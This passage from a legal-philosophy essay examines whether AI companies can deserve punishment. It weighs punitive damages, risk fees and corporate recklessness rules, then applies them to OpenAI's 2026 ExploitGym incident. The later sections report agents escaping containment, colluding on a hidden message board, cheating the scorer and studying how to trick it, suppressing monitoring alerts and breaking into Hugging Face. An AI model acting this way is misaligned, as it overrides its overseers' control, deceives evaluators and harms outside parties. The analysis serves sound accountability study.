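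Some defenders of corporate blame could accept much of this, since Christian List and Philip Pettit also assume that group agents do not matter for their own sake. So there is fairly wide agreement that a company could not complain on its own behalf about a penalty it did not deserve. This removes one objection to such a penalty, but anyone who wants to impose it still needs a positive reason, and has to answer the objections of the company's owners and employees, who do have rights.

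### Reasons that come from the state's duties to citizens

Thomas sorts the reasons for corporate criminal law into three groups. Economic theories treat criminal law as one more way to deter harm. Moral agency theories hold that companies must be capable of deserving blame before courts can convict them. Political theories, like moral agency theories, hold that criminal law has a special moral character, but they base it on what the state owes its citizens rather than on the company's capacity to deserve blame. Thomas finds the political theories the most promising.

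He thinks economic theories tend to be self-defeating. A prosecutor has to meet a higher standard of proof than a civil plaintiff and respect more procedural protections, so if deterrence were the only aim, she would usually do better to seek a civil penalty. Weil's proposal avoids this difficulty because it belongs to civil law.

Political theorists disagree about the purpose of convicting a company. Samuel Buell thinks a conviction expresses the judgment that an organization "has arranged itself badly". David Uhlmann emphasizes that it shows the state will not tolerate certain massive harms. Gregory Gilchrist worries that if the state never prosecuted companies, it would appear to favour them over ordinary people. The law already lets companies own property, make contracts and sue, and Thomas himself thinks it would be unfair to everyone else if they had these benefits but were exempt from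 criminal law, given that they can both cause and avoid the harms it forbids.

He supports this with John Rawls's distinction between asking why a society should have a practice such as criminal punishment and asking why a court should punish a particular defendant. Thomas answers the first question by appealing to the state's duty to protect and respect its citizens. The second depends, in his view, on whether the company broke the law and had a fair chance not to. Neither answer requires the company to have a mind that deserves to suffer.

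Thomas also gives the main objections. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler compares convicting a company to the old English practice of deodand, in which a cart or sword that had killed someone was forfeited. If people are only venting their anger, Thomas writes, the state should hesitate to indulge them, especially since the punishment falls on real people. It is also unclear which of the competing messages a conviction sends.

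Another problem is that condemning a company means claiming that it did something wrong, and the claim can be false. Buell's message would be true of the laboratory, which relied on a two-page summary to pass information from its safety team to its board. But it would be true because the laboratory had a bad procedure that it could have changed, and Kendy Hess or Pettit would blame the laboratory for much the same reason. The political theorist therefore doesn't need a full theory of corporate blame, but the fact that citizens want someone condemned is not enough. If the laboratory had been well organized but unlucky, convicting it to reassure the public would be dishonest, even if the laboratory had no right to complain.

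Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, accuse many writers on corporate blame of starting from the wish to hold companies responsible and then building a theory to permit it. They cite Patricia Werhane's worry that companies would otherwise be "let off the moral hook", and they think Pettit's responsibility gap has the same fault. Political theories have the advantage of openly offering this wish as their reason. But a strong public wish to convict a company may show only that the public is angry.

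### Whether the payment is a punishment or a price

If punishment requires a wrong and condemnation for it, a payment under Weil's scheme is a price. One test is how people should react if the laboratory paid the $80 billion in full and then released another model with the same risk. If the payment was a price, nobody has grounds to be angry, because the laboratory bought something it was entitled to buy, whereas if it was a punishment, doing the same thing again makes matters worse.

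Weil could reply that the name doesn't matter as long as developers take care. But jurors who hear the word "punitive" may think they are being asked to express outrage, and would then base the amount on their anger instead of the risk. The word would also bring undeserved disgrace on a careful laboratory. "Risk charge" would be a more accurate name, but courts can already award punitive damages, while a legislature would probably have to create a new charge. The independent researcher Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that even under the old name, Weil's use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate constitutional due process and would require a change affecting all of tort law.

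If the payment is a price, Weil has given a reason to make a blameless company pay but not to punish it.

### Whether shareholders become a means

John Hasnas argued that fining a company uses its shareholders as a means, because prosecutors rely on the threat of shareholders' losses to make the company police its staff. The best reply about shareholders is that a company that deserves a penalty owes it, so the money was never theirs. Someone who thinks a company need not deserve its punishment cannot give that reply.

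A defender of this view can answer the objection that punishing a company uses its shareholders, if she admits that the penalty is a price. A company that pollutes a river must pay for the damage before it pays dividends, and few people think this uses the shareholders. Likewise, an AI company can be charged for a release that put $80 billion of expected cost on strangers without using its shareholders.

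The multiplier makes this reply harder to accept. Suppose ten laboratories each take a risk worth $80 billion, and on average one of them has a near miss. To charge for the whole risk, a court would have to take $800 billion from that one and nothing from the other nine. Its shareholders might say that they are paying for nine other companies. If they knew the odds when they invested, they could not complain about them, since the odds were the same for all ten. But the teachers' pension fund did not know them. If an insurer were willing to cover the charge, every laboratory could pay a steady premium instead, which would look much more like an ordinary business cost and less like an example made of one company.

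### Coffee's deterrence trap

A fine can deter a company only if the company can pay it. In a 1981 article, "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick", John Coffee called this problem the deterrence trap. He imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If it had an 8 percent chance of being caught, only a penalty of at least $12.5 million would make the crime a bad bet. The company does not have that much, so no fine could deter it.

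Weil designed his proposal for companies that could never pay for a catastrophe, but they may also be unable to pay the damages awarded after a near miss. Few companies could pay $800 billion. Once an award is large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing it does not deter the company further.

How much this matters depends on what the award has to achieve. The laboratory earned an extra $60 million by releasing its model three months early. If waiting would have removed a one-in-ten chance of a near miss, an award of $600 million would have cancelled the expected gain, and a large developer could pay that. The trap is much harder to escape if the safe choice means giving up a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Weil's damages are therefore more likely to persuade a laboratory to delay a model than to abandon it.

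Coffee also warned that managers do not always want what is best for the company. A chief executive who expects to lose his job if a competitor launches first may accept a one-in-ten chance of ruining the company, since he loses the job either way. Misjudgment has a similar effect, because if he wrongly believes that a near miss is a one-in-1,000 event, he will treat a $600 million award as an expected cost of only $600,000. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes the leading AI companies as a young industry with overconfident founders and an intense race for market share, and both would make distant penalties easier to ignore. Weil proposes requiring insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also has to approve the risk before release.

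### Charging for the risk in advance

In his 2024 paper, Trout doubted that the damages would influence developers much even if courts allowed them. Near misses that share a cause with catastrophes might be hard to find. Juries would lack some of the relevant information, and their estimates of the connection would vary from case to case. The signal to developers would be so confused that they might rather spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

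He proposed a compulsory government scheme instead. Each developer above a certain scale would pay a fee for every training run, and the government would cover the catastrophes. To set the fees, it would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them more for answers that were more common than the respondents as a group had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as each expert expects most of the others to be honest. The fees could help pay for safety research, with more public money for projects that many developers supported. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) admits that under his own approach developers would do too little safety research, because they cannot keep its benefits to themselves. This funding would address that gap.

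Trout describes his fee as a tax on risk from another angle, and paying it implies no blame. A laboratory would pay even if it never had a near miss, so the court would not need to multiply anything by ten. But the fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion, which would stop most training runs. At one in a billion it would be $80 million. Like Weil's damages, the fee depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, and Weil argues that a jury is better placed to estimate it because the jurors have seen how the system failed. Trout also wants the fee to depend on the computing power used in training, on a scale that stays fixed between surveys. A laboratory that ignored its safety team might then pay the same as one that listened. Trout himself criticizes the fees that US nuclear plants once paid for government cover, because those fees depended on a plant's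 maximum power and gave its operator no reason to run it carefully.

Another proposal, published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make the leading AI companies jointly pay for any damage that one of them could not afford, which would give them a reason to watch each other. This is the clearest case of paying without deserving it, since a careful company would owe money for a rival's disaster. The arrangement would be indefensible as a punishment, but it is fairly ordinary as a shared insurance fund.

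Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, argue that insurance without liability would not make developers bear their costs, because a company that would owe nothing has nothing to insure. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would duplicate cover that people already have and could leave them worse off if the gain in safety were smaller than the extra cost of insurance. Anyone who defends liability payments only by their effects has to count that cost.

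Insurance can also make companies less careful, because an insured company loses less when things go wrong. Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, thinks the benefits could outweigh this if one specialist insurer, preferably owned by its customers, covered the few major developers for catastrophes. He doubts that such an insurer would appear unless governments required the coverage. Ordinary insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

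## Whether a frontier AI company can itself be reckless

The damages Gabriel Weil proposes and the fees Cristian Trout proposes could be imposed without establishing a company's state of mind. A retributivist who wants to punish a company for taking a risk has to establish it, because recklessness means consciously disregarding the risk. A company has no brain, so courts rely on rules for attributing mental states to it, and these differ so much that a court in Boston might find a company reckless on facts that would clear it in London.

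### Rules that look for one guilty person

Federal courts in the United States still follow the rule that Justice Day applied to the railroad, known as respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this rule, a court looks at the mental state of the employee who committed the offence. If he acted within the scope of his job and meant at least partly to benefit the company, the company is guilty too, however junior he was.

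A company can be convicted of an employee's crime even if the employee disobeyed orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a fund for attracting conventions. His superiors had told him twice to stay out of the boycott, and he testified that he ignored them because he was angry with the supplier's representative. A federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction.

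A retributivist can't accept this rule as a test of what Hilton deserved, because the company had a sensible policy and repeated it to the man who broke it. The rule makes more sense for compensation, where someone has to bear the loss and the employer is usually a better choice than the victim.

Many US courts are stricter about punitive damages. Under section 909 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's act only if the employer or one of its managers authorized or later approved the act, if they were reckless in hiring or keeping someone unfit for the job, or if the employee was a manager acting within the scope of the job. The judge in the *Exxon Valdez* case told jurors much the same about managers, and the Supreme Court split evenly over whether he was right under maritime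 law.

Under California law, a manager's recklessness counts as the company's only in some cases. Section 3294(b) of the Civil Code requires a plaintiff to show that an officer, director or managing agent authorized or approved the wrong, was personally guilty of malice, fraud or oppression, or knowingly employed an unfit person with conscious disregard for other people's safety. The state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that managing agents are people whose decisions ultimately determine company policy. Captain Hazelwood probably would not qualify, because he commanded one tanker under rules that other people had written.

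British courts traditionally asked whether the offender was the company's "directing mind". In a 1971 case, a Tesco supermarket went on advertising cut-price washing powder after it had run out. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager, one of several hundred, was too junior for his mistake to count as Tesco's. The prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster later failed under the same approach. In 2023 Parliament made companies liable for economic crimes, such as fraud, that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends this to all offences. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so the head of safety testing at an AI company might well count.

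A retributivist should prefer these rules to respondeat superior. On Peter French's view, a company decides through its own procedures. Someone who sets company policy uses those procedures, so her reckless decision is plausibly the company's own. But each rule still requires one fairly senior person who knew enough to be reckless. The owner of a five-person firm reads every complaint, while the directors of a large company may see only a two-page summary. A company therefore becomes harder to convict as it grows, and harder still if bad news seldom reaches its senior managers.

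### Rules that look at the whole company

US banks have to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A Bank of New England customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the federal appeals court in Boston approved this instruction. The court reasoned that companies divide their work into small pieces and could otherwise plead ignorance of things their staff collectively knew.

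The court did not let jurors establish the bank's intent in the same way. They could convict only if the bank had broken the law willfully, although they could infer this from its flagrant indifference to its duties. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government add up what innocent employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

The caution seems right. Suppose Ann knows that a bridge is down and Bob knows that a train is coming, and neither can reach the other. Their railway has not consciously disregarded anything, though it may be badly run. If instead Ann's report was on Bob's desk, and the railway routinely sent out trains before anyone had read the reports, the railway would be much closer to recklessness. A retributivist can pool what employees know to work out what a company was in a position to realize, but she needs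 other evidence that it disregarded the danger.

Australia's federal Criminal Code (1995) lets prosecutors use a company's culture as evidence that it was reckless. The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either across the company or in the part where the offence took place. A company is taken to have permitted an offence if its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence, or if it failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Prosecutors have rarely relied on these provisions, perhaps because an attitude is harder to prove to a jury than the contents of an email.

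A retributivist could accept part of this, because a company that tolerates a dangerous practice has noticed it and let it continue, which is close to recklessness. But she would object to punishing a company as reckless when it merely failed to build a good culture, since it may only have been careless.

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, proposes a more concrete approach, which she calls systems intentionality. She argues that a company's state of mind shows in its systems, meaning the policies and practices it regularly uses to get things done. A court can ask what the company's system would ordinarily bring about and treat the company as intending or knowing that result, without having to find a guilty individual or assess the office atmosphere.

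In 2015 Captain Cook College, a private Australian college whose students could borrow their fees from the government, dropped two checks that had kept unsuitable or unwilling students from running up debts. Enrolments and revenue rose sharply. In 2024 the High Court of Australia upheld findings that the college had acted unconscionably. A court following Bant would not need a memo in which a manager wished students harm, because the college had the checks in place knowing about the problem and then removed them.

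Bant's test has difficulty with systems that go wrong. A company whose machines reliably produce cracked bolts does not intend to make them. But if it finds out, keeps the machines running and ships the bolts, it has accepted the result, and a retributivist can treat that as a choice. This is close to Kendy Hess's view that a company's commitments show in how it behaves over time.

So a retributivist who thinks companies can deserve blame has good reason to accept three grounds for punishing one: meeting Bant's test, meeting the part of Australia's test that concerns tolerated practices, and reckless decisions by the people who set its policy. A retributivist who agrees with Manuel Velasquez that only people act would reject all three, though she might still use them to decide who pays compensation.

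### What people at OpenAI knew

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. The agents escaped that isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

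Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They then worried that the automatic scorer would notice, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked and trick it.

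The following dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for one another on an internal file service and reached the internet | An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
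| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the file service | The leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed after repairs | The same leaders, presumably |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the agents to the attack | OpenAI's security staff, who told Hugging Face |

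Staff had noticed the message board twice before the people in charge of the July response learned of it. OpenAI has not said whether those people failed to ask or their colleagues failed to tell them. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

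Almost everything in the right-hand column comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in protecting its reputation. METR and Redwood had agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and Greenblatt says explicitly that they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its own report. But OpenAI did disclose the late-May sighting and the advice of 27 June, both of which embarrass it and could have been left out. It also conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, though only with hindsight.

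### Applying the rules to the July attack

Under respondeat superior, a prosecutor would start with the on-call staff of 27 June. They knew that agents were using an improvised channel to move through OpenAI's network, and they let the test continue. If one of them was reckless, so was OpenAI. But they may have made only an ordinary mistake. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that they knew about the internet access another team had seen in May, and without knowing about it, they might reasonably have thought that only OpenAI's own machines were at risk.

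Under California's rule on punitive damages, attention would shift to whoever let the tests resume on 7 July, two days after OpenAI took the file service offline. Responders had by then found signs of a serious break-in, and their repairs, which included limiting the requests agents could make, suggest they knew agents were involved. The public does not know whether anyone who decided to resume the tests was senior enough to be a managing agent. The repairs also count in favour of whoever made that decision, since someone who tries to remove a danger and wrongly believes she has succeeded is usually careless and not reckless. A British prosecutor would face the same problem, and would also have to show that a senior manager had committed a specific crime.

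OpenAI looks more reckless when its employees' knowledge is added together. Some knew that agents could message one another and get onto the internet, others knew that agents were probing the network, and others knew that an intruder had taken control of a server. Together they knew nearly everything needed to foresee an attack on an outsider. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, nobody had combined this knowledge, either alone or in a meeting.

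A retributivist would want to know why the sighting wasn't properly reported. If OpenAI had a good procedure for reporting such sightings and one message was lost, it was unlucky. Having no procedure would be harder to excuse, because the company had trained the model behind the attack to persist at tasks and work with other agents, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes. A company that deliberately makes its agents more persistent should expect them to try to get past their restrictions.

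Under Bant's test, a court would look at what normally happened when something went wrong. According to OpenAI, a test that had set off an alert kept going unless someone decided to stop it. A company might choose that arrangement because it cared more about finishing tests than containing them, or because it had never had an alert of this kind and was used to false alarms. One decision in June is weak evidence of a system, and the case against OpenAI would be much stronger if it had kept the same arrangement after July.

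OpenAI's training also rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the example of an agent that broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI says it fixes most such faults when it finds them, and it found this one only after the attack. Like the factory that has not yet noticed the cracked bolts, it did not know about the fault. The reward therefore doesn't show that OpenAI intended its agents to cheat, though someone who applied Bant's test mechanically might conclude that it did.

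The risk also has to be unjustifiable, which depends partly on why OpenAI runs the tests. It uses ExploitGym to learn what safeguards a model needs before release, so stopping the tests harms safety as well as costing money. That is a good reason to test dangerous models but a weak reason to restart on 7 July, because OpenAI could have investigated the break-in for a few more weeks and still had time to test before release, and the model that did most of the damage was not meant for release.

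### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He said in a public statement that the Hugging Face attack was the result of "an internal culture" that, in his view, puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In the 31-page filing, he similarly accuses OpenAI of "disregard for public safety and the known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

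As of mid-November, no court had ruled on these allegations. Bonta's office claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and no proper oversight. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes two further claims that bear on recklessness. OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had made only 27 such incidents public. On 20 September, after OpenAI tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped again and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

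OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company, although every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

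The reply about other laboratories partly answers the claim about culture. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their models hacked real systems during tests. If careful and careless companies alike have such incidents, a jury can infer little from an incident about which kind OpenAI is. But a risk does not become justifiable because competitors take it too, just as rebates would not have been justifiable in 1909 even if every railroad had been paying them.

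The 80 incidents may also include many small ones, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that they are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. A long list could mean that OpenAI tolerated escapes, or that it looked for them harder than anyone else. To decide which, a court would need to know what OpenAI did after each incident. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

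Bonta could win without proving that OpenAI was reckless. He is suing for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and is asking a judge to order changes, take away profits and impose civil penalties. A court can find a business practice unfair without finding that anyone consciously disregarded a risk, so a victory might leave the question of the company's state of mind unanswered, as the Supreme Court did in 1909.

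### When agents do what no human directed

OpenAI says that in the July attack, agents took dangerous actions that "no human directed". None of the traditional attribution rules fits this easily, since they all begin with something a person did. Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) that the law leaves a responsibility gap in such cases. He argues that an AI agent cannot be guilty because the law treats it as software without a mind, and its developer may escape blame because nobody could predict what the agent would do.

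California has closed part of this gap. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that under a law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. But a company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, and the law does not establish recklessness where plaintiffs have to prove it.

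The simplest approach is to treat the agents as tools. A court would then ignore what went on inside them and ask what the people who ran them knew, as it would with an owner whose dog has bitten someone. Krook's point about prediction is weaker for OpenAI than for most developers, because by July its staff had seen its agents get past their restrictions more than once. They were familiar with the general kind of behaviour, so they did not need to foresee the new target.

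Mihailis Diamantis, the law professor who wants to abolish corporate fines, proposes in "Employed Algorithms" (2023) that courts hold a company liable for what an algorithm does, as if it were a human employee, when the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. He worries that companies will otherwise escape liability by replacing people with software. OpenAI benefited from testing its agents. It arguably controlled them too, even though they had just escaped, because it had trained them, set their tasks and could shut them down, much as Hilton could train and dismiss its purchasing agent.

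Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, makes a similar claim in a lawsuit it filed on 29 September. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or willful blindness. Some evidence supports the claim about the agents. OpenAI has published parts of their written reasoning, in which one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" but would help it reach its goal. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, and paused until a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

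If a human contractor had written those notes, a jury could easily find that he knew he was trespassing. It is less clear that an AI agent's text records a belief in the sense that matters for blame. But a retributivist does not have to settle this, because even if the agents did know, attributing their knowledge to OpenAI would be respondeat superior, which she has already rejected for the hotel.

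A judge could accept a different argument, drawn from employment law. Under California's rule and the Restatement, an employer may owe punitive damages for recklessly keeping an unfit employee at work. If an officer of OpenAI knew that a model habitually broke out of its restrictions, and gave it hacking tasks with its safeguards off and no stronger containment, the officer would personally have been reckless. California's statute covers human employees, so a judge would have to extend it, but the comparison rightly places the blame on the officer who knowingly took the risk.

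Diamantis had earlier made a bolder suggestion in "The Extended Corporate Mind" (2020), which draws on an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Diamantis argues that a company's mind can similarly extend to its automated systems, so courts should sometimes treat the company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its algorithms do.

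Treating a system's plans as the company's own works well for a bank that lets software decide who gets a loan. It does not mean that OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing the model, not using it to make the company's decisions.

It also doesn't follow that OpenAI knew everything on its servers. Otto's notebook counts as his memory only because he habitually looks in it, and a notebook that someone else hid in his attic wouldn't count. The agents' messages had been on an internal file service since May, but until an employee or a monitoring program read them, they were more like the hidden notebook. The security alert of 27 June is different, because OpenAI had set up the tool that sent it to warn of this kind of activity, and someone responded.

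Diamantis's idea will matter more as companies hand over safety decisions to software. OpenAI has promised to alert staff within 30 minutes if monitoring finds a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. Software would then sometimes decide whether an experiment continues. If its designers set it to ignore a certain kind of escape because pauses are expensive, a court could fairly call that OpenAI's decision, even if no employee was watching when the escape happened.

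Krook thinks punishing AI agents is impractical. He would instead make developers liable through rules on how they govern themselves and through strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability would close the gap by dropping the question of what the company knew, so it gives a retributivist no reason to think that punishment is deserved.

### Florida's criminal inquiry

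In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI shares responsibility for a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, in which two people died and six were injured. According to the authorities, the accused man had asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest, and his last question was about his shotgun's safety mechanism. WLRN's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* quotes Uthmeier as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "we would be charging them with murder". He later added to the investigation a case in which a man allegedly stabbed two students to death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could find online and did not encourage a crime.

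Krook describes an English case that seems to support Uthmeier's comparison. A young man told a chatbot companion called Sarai that he meant to kill the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". He climbed into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow before police arrested him. Krook thinks that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. But the comparison does not show what the chatbot's maker knew, since a company may be unaware of the conversation, whereas a person who encourages a killer understands his plan.

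According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, Florida would have to prove that the AI system's developer intended it to help with crimes, knew that criminal use was likely, or consciously ignored clear risks in its design. Uthmeier has therefore subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. Bant would want this kind of record because it shows how the company normally handled a threat.

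Mondaq compares the inquiry with a civil case in New Mexico, where a jury found Meta liable after hearing that the company had been warned repeatedly about harm to children, kept the designs that contributed to it and misled the public about safety. Florida would need similar evidence and would have to meet a higher standard of proof. In a separate civil suit, Florida accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If documents confirmed this, they would be stronger evidence of recklessness than ChatGPT's messages to the gunman.

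Another weakness of the criminal theory is that it requires more than recklessness. Uthmeier's office relies on a Florida law under which someone who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Florida's standard jury instructions require such a helper to have consciously intended the crime, and it is hard to imagine anyone at OpenAI wanting a shooting. A charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence would be closer to what critics accuse the company of. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks any prosecution would be difficult, and he worries about AI companies monitoring users and guessing which of them are planning crimes.

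In one way, OpenAI is in a better position in Florida than over Hugging Face. Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compares ChatGPT to a car whose driver kills someone, and she would not blame the manufacturer. The Hugging Face case had no equivalent of the driver, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, on its own machines, and set them to work on hacking.

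### Whether a company's own warnings count against it

Bonta also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The Associated Press reports that he cites two more recent publications. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He sees these as evidence that OpenAI knew how dangerous its work was.

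A company's public warnings are good evidence that it knew of a risk. If it has told the world that its technology could attack computer networks, it can't claim that the possibility never occurred to it. But recklessness also requires disregard, and people who take a danger seriously tend to talk about it. A surgeon isn't reckless merely because he knows, and tells his patient, that one operation in a hundred is fatal. If he then operates drunk, his earlier warning makes his conduct worse. A company's warnings therefore have to be considered together with what it did next.

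It also matters how specific a warning is. A 2018 statement that AI might one day help hackers is of little use in judging whether OpenAI should have resumed tests on 7 July 2026. What its own staff saw in late May is much more relevant, though no public warning mentioned it at the time. Unlike the surgeon's patient, Hugging Face had not agreed to the risk, and a general public warning gave it no practical way to protect itself from that week's experiment.

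If juries treat every published warning as an admission, company lawyers will advise silence, and regulators and competitors will learn less. The law already addresses a similar problem with repairs. In California and federal courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use a defendant's repairs after an accident to prove that it was at fault, partly because people might otherwise put off repairs. A legislature could protect warnings in the same way, but that would also help a company that warned everyone and did nothing else. It seems better to let jurors hear the warnings and to make sure they also hear what the company spent, delayed or stopped because of them.

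Public reassurances count against a company more than warnings do. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped while telling the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. If the employees who wrote those reassurances didn't ask the colleagues who had seen the escapes, the statements were careless. If the writers had seen the escapes themselves, they were hiding a danger they understood.

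OpenAI's own words may matter most as evidence about what happened after it wrote them. In August it called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and explained how agents had escaped and why staff had not stopped them sooner. Before then, it could plausibly say that no one had connected the available information. If California proves that an agent escaped again on 20 September, that OpenAI noticed within minutes and that the run still continued for two hours, OpenAI would no longer have that excuse for the delay.

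## Whether a company can deserve punishment when no one was harmed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the water utility had to pay for repairs, so both have grounds for complaint. Suppose instead that the utility's contractor had noticed the hypothetical laboratory's model probing the pump controls and had disconnected it in time. The board would still have overridden the warning and endangered the same people, but nobody would have lost anything. Most retributivists would still punish a person who knowingly took such a risk, but punishing a company for it is harder to justify.

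### Whether results add to desert

The criminal law professors Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan think that if two men drive home equally drunk and one hits a child, both deserve the same punishment. Each man chose to drive, but whether a child stepped into the road was not up to him. In *The Locus of Culpability*, Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2012) deny that the results of an act make anyone more blameworthy. They think a person becomes culpable by acting in a way that unleashes an unjustifiable risk of harm that the person no longer completely controls.

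Michael Moore thinks both men deserve punishment, but that the man who hit the child deserves more, because doing harm adds to what a culpable person deserves. Part of his evidence is that a driver who has killed a child feels far guiltier than one who merely might have, which Moore thinks is appropriate. He also argues that if luck in results cannot affect desert, there is no reason why other kinds of luck should, such as whether a friend offered the man a fourth drink or whether he grew up among careful people. Nobody would then deserve anything. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that a moment's sober thought could have stopped either man from driving, whatever his upbringing, but could not have changed where the child was.

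This is a disagreement about how much punishment a human offender deserves for a near miss, but for a company the answer can determine whether it deserves any punishment at all.

### One company, several people

Someone who doubts that companies have minds may still want to punish one after a disaster like the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, even if nobody can say what the company was thinking. Moore's view gives this some support, because it treats the deaths as a reason for more punishment, but only for someone already culpable. Without the deaths, the only thing left to punish is the company's own reckless choice, and critics of corporate punishment say companies don't make such choices.

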